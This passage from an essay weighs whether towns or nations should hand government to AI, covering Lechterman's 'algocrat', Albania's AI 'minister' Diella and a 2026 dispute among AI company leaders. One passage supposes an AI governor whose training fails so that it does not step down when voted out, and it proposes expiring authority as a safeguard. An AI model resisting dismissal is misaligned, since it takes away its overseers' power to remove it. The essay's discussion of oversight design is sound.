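They also need people who can take over, and after ten years under an AI there may be few. Mill gave a similar warning about the subjects of a good despot. The cost of relearning how to run a town helps keep a mediocre governor in office. Suppose the AI wastes $100 per resident each year compared with a council, and restoring the council would cost each resident $600. If the next vote is five years away, dismissing the AI would save Ana $500 by then but cost her $600. She has reason to keep it unless she looks further ahead, and the same will be true at the next vote. The town could reduce the cost of restoring the council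 by keeping a small staff who run everything without the AI for one month a year.

Finally, somebody has to carry out the dismissal. If the company that runs the governor controls the town's passwords and bank accounts, residents who vote "no" can only ask the company to give up control. Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight, and a governor with such training might step down willingly, but the training might fail and the company might not cooperate. A safer rule would make the governor's power to sign payments expire the day after each vote unless the residents had renewed it. The bank would then stop honouring the governor's orders without anyone having to switch off the AI. Like Rousseau's fixed dates for assemblies, this rule would keep the government from getting its way by doing nothing.

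The residents would have to cast these votes themselves, like any vote on what proxies may do.

### Lechterman's perfect politician

An AI might govern so well that nobody ever wanted to say no to it. Many people already like the idea of AI in government. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. The figure was over 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain.

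Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitized. It knows what citizens want, but it decides which wishes deserve weight rather than simply adding them up. Because it governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good, it is a trustee for the whole population.

The algocrat threatens two of the main defences of democracy. If it reliably gets better results, instrumentalists would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation. Egalitarians may have no objection either, since the algocrat is not a member of society who could rank above the others. Lechterman argues that the remaining defence is our interest in living in a world of our own making. People might feel like strangers under laws that served them perfectly, because the laws did not come from them.

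The step about results depends on the word "reliably". Residents can measure whether the roads improve. If the algocrat closes the school and explains that justice requires it, they can check this only against their own judgment about justice, which the argument assumes is worse than the algocrat's. They might come to trust the algocrat after its reasons had persuaded them in many cases, but they would have to keep thinking about such questions themselves.

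*Algorithmic augmentation of democracy* (2022) gives some support to Lechterman's challenge. It considers four changes, from online voting to replacing all human legislators with algorithms, and tests them against Robert Dahl's account of democracy and Lon Fuller's account of the rule of law. It concludes that the more extreme changes need not be worse by either standard. But one of Dahl's criteria is that citizens have the final say over what goes on the agenda. An artificial legislature could hardly meet that criterion unless citizens could call a vote on the legislature's own future.

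### Who owns the ruler?

The egalitarian step looks weaker because some people own, train and maintain the algocrat. Ten engineers who could change its idea of justice with an update would stand above everyone else in town. So would the owners of a company that could change 900 proxies' votes.

Under public ownership, the officials in charge of the system would have the same power as private owners. An algocrat that maintained itself and that no human could alter would remove this inequality, because everybody would be equally powerless, as under the deity's algorithm that Lovett and Zuehl imagine. But the residents would then no longer be sovereign, because they could not remove the algocrat. They can be both equal and sovereign only if they all share equally in the power to change the ruler.

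Residents can share that power by voting, but a few people still have to type the commands. The town could give keys to nine residents drawn by lot and require six of them to approve any change, so a conspirator would have to win over six people. But four keyholders could then keep a dismissed governor in office by refusing to sign. This is another reason to let the governor's authority expire by default, so that dismissing it requires no signatures.

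These precautions would make Ana an equal member of a body that can dismiss the ruler. That would give her much more power than the subjects of a benevolent king have, but she would still have no part in writing the rules she lives under.

### Albania's AI "minister"

No country has an algocrat, but since September 2025 Albania has had an AI "minister", Diella, which the government presented as a way to fight corruption in public contracts. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that Albania's state information agency built the original chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), investigators were looking into allegations that the agency had rigged tenders. A bidder cannot bribe Diella but could try to bribe the people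 who built it.

The president's decree makes Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, according to Top Channel's *Ministrja Diella mbetet pjesë e qeverisë, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e opozitës* (2026). It gives Diella no powers of its own. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant passages, and the court refused on 8 October 2026.

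In its announcement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The court said it could not review the decrees because they affected only the prime minister's position and laid down no general rule. It also said that the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between branches of government, and that it could not examine a minister's eligibility when there was no actual minister.

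The full judgment followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court called Diella an instrument for processing data in public tenders. In law it is neither a minister nor a ministry, and it has no rights or capacity to act. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional.

Diella therefore keeps its title, and Rama answers for what it does. Press reports of the ruling don't mention any contract that Diella has awarded, so there is no good evidence that it has governed anything. But if officials approved whatever ranking of bids the software produced, it would in practice be choosing the winners, whatever its legal status. To find out whether they do, one would need to know how often they depart from its rankings, and why.

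The ruling is fairly reassuring on Rousseau's second question, because Albanians who dislike Diella can vote against Rama, the human who holds the office. It is less reassuring on the first. The court ruled out, in principle, a transfer of power to AI, but found that this group of lawmakers could not challenge the decrees that gave a program a minister's title.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies took up the argument about handing power to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The article also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society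 would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse.

His rivals defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, Castro reports, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

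Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he, too, called letting AI govern a "terrible idea". He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that efficiency and security never justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he thinks letting AI complete tasks is clearly desirable in many cases because it will save lives. But he would consider limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly or where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision. He accused rivals of repeating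 slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products.

Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject government by AI. They dispute whether Anthropic's leaders have always rejected it, and whether anyone's products match what they say. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Some of those remarks fit his distinction, since braking before a collision is a task even though it is life-critical. An essay he wrote in 2024 fits less well. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this as one possibility, not as a plan.

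People who favour more delegation often point to self-driving cars. They argue that once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths. This argument works for driving because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. It is much weaker for closing a school, because residents disagree about what a good result would be, and a long record of good driving is no evidence on that question.

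Even an ordinary task can contain a decision of this kind. The council might ask an AI to route the town's only bus so as to save residents the most time. A route past the factories saves 60 commuters ten minutes each, or 600 minutes. A route past the flats saves 20 schoolchildren 25 minutes each, or 500 minutes, so the AI picks the factories. But if each minute a child spends on a dark road counted as one and a half commuter minutes, the flats would win by 750 to 600. Setting that weight is an act of governing, and finding the best route is a task only once somebody has set it. Amodei's distinction is sound, but a town has to apply it within each task as well as between tasks.

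Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the larger danger is resignation. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), based on a lecture at Harvard, considers where more capable AI might lead society. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), the lecture's main claim is that people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. A people who handed over power out of resignation would hardly have authorized it freely.

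A people might also hand over daily government gradually. A town could give software the bus routes one year, the builders' contracts the next and the school places after that, each as a separate task, until little was left for the council to decide. No one would have asked the residents whether they wanted an AI to govern them. The town would catch this if it asked Rousseau's first question every few years about all the software in the town hall, whether or not anyone called it a governor.
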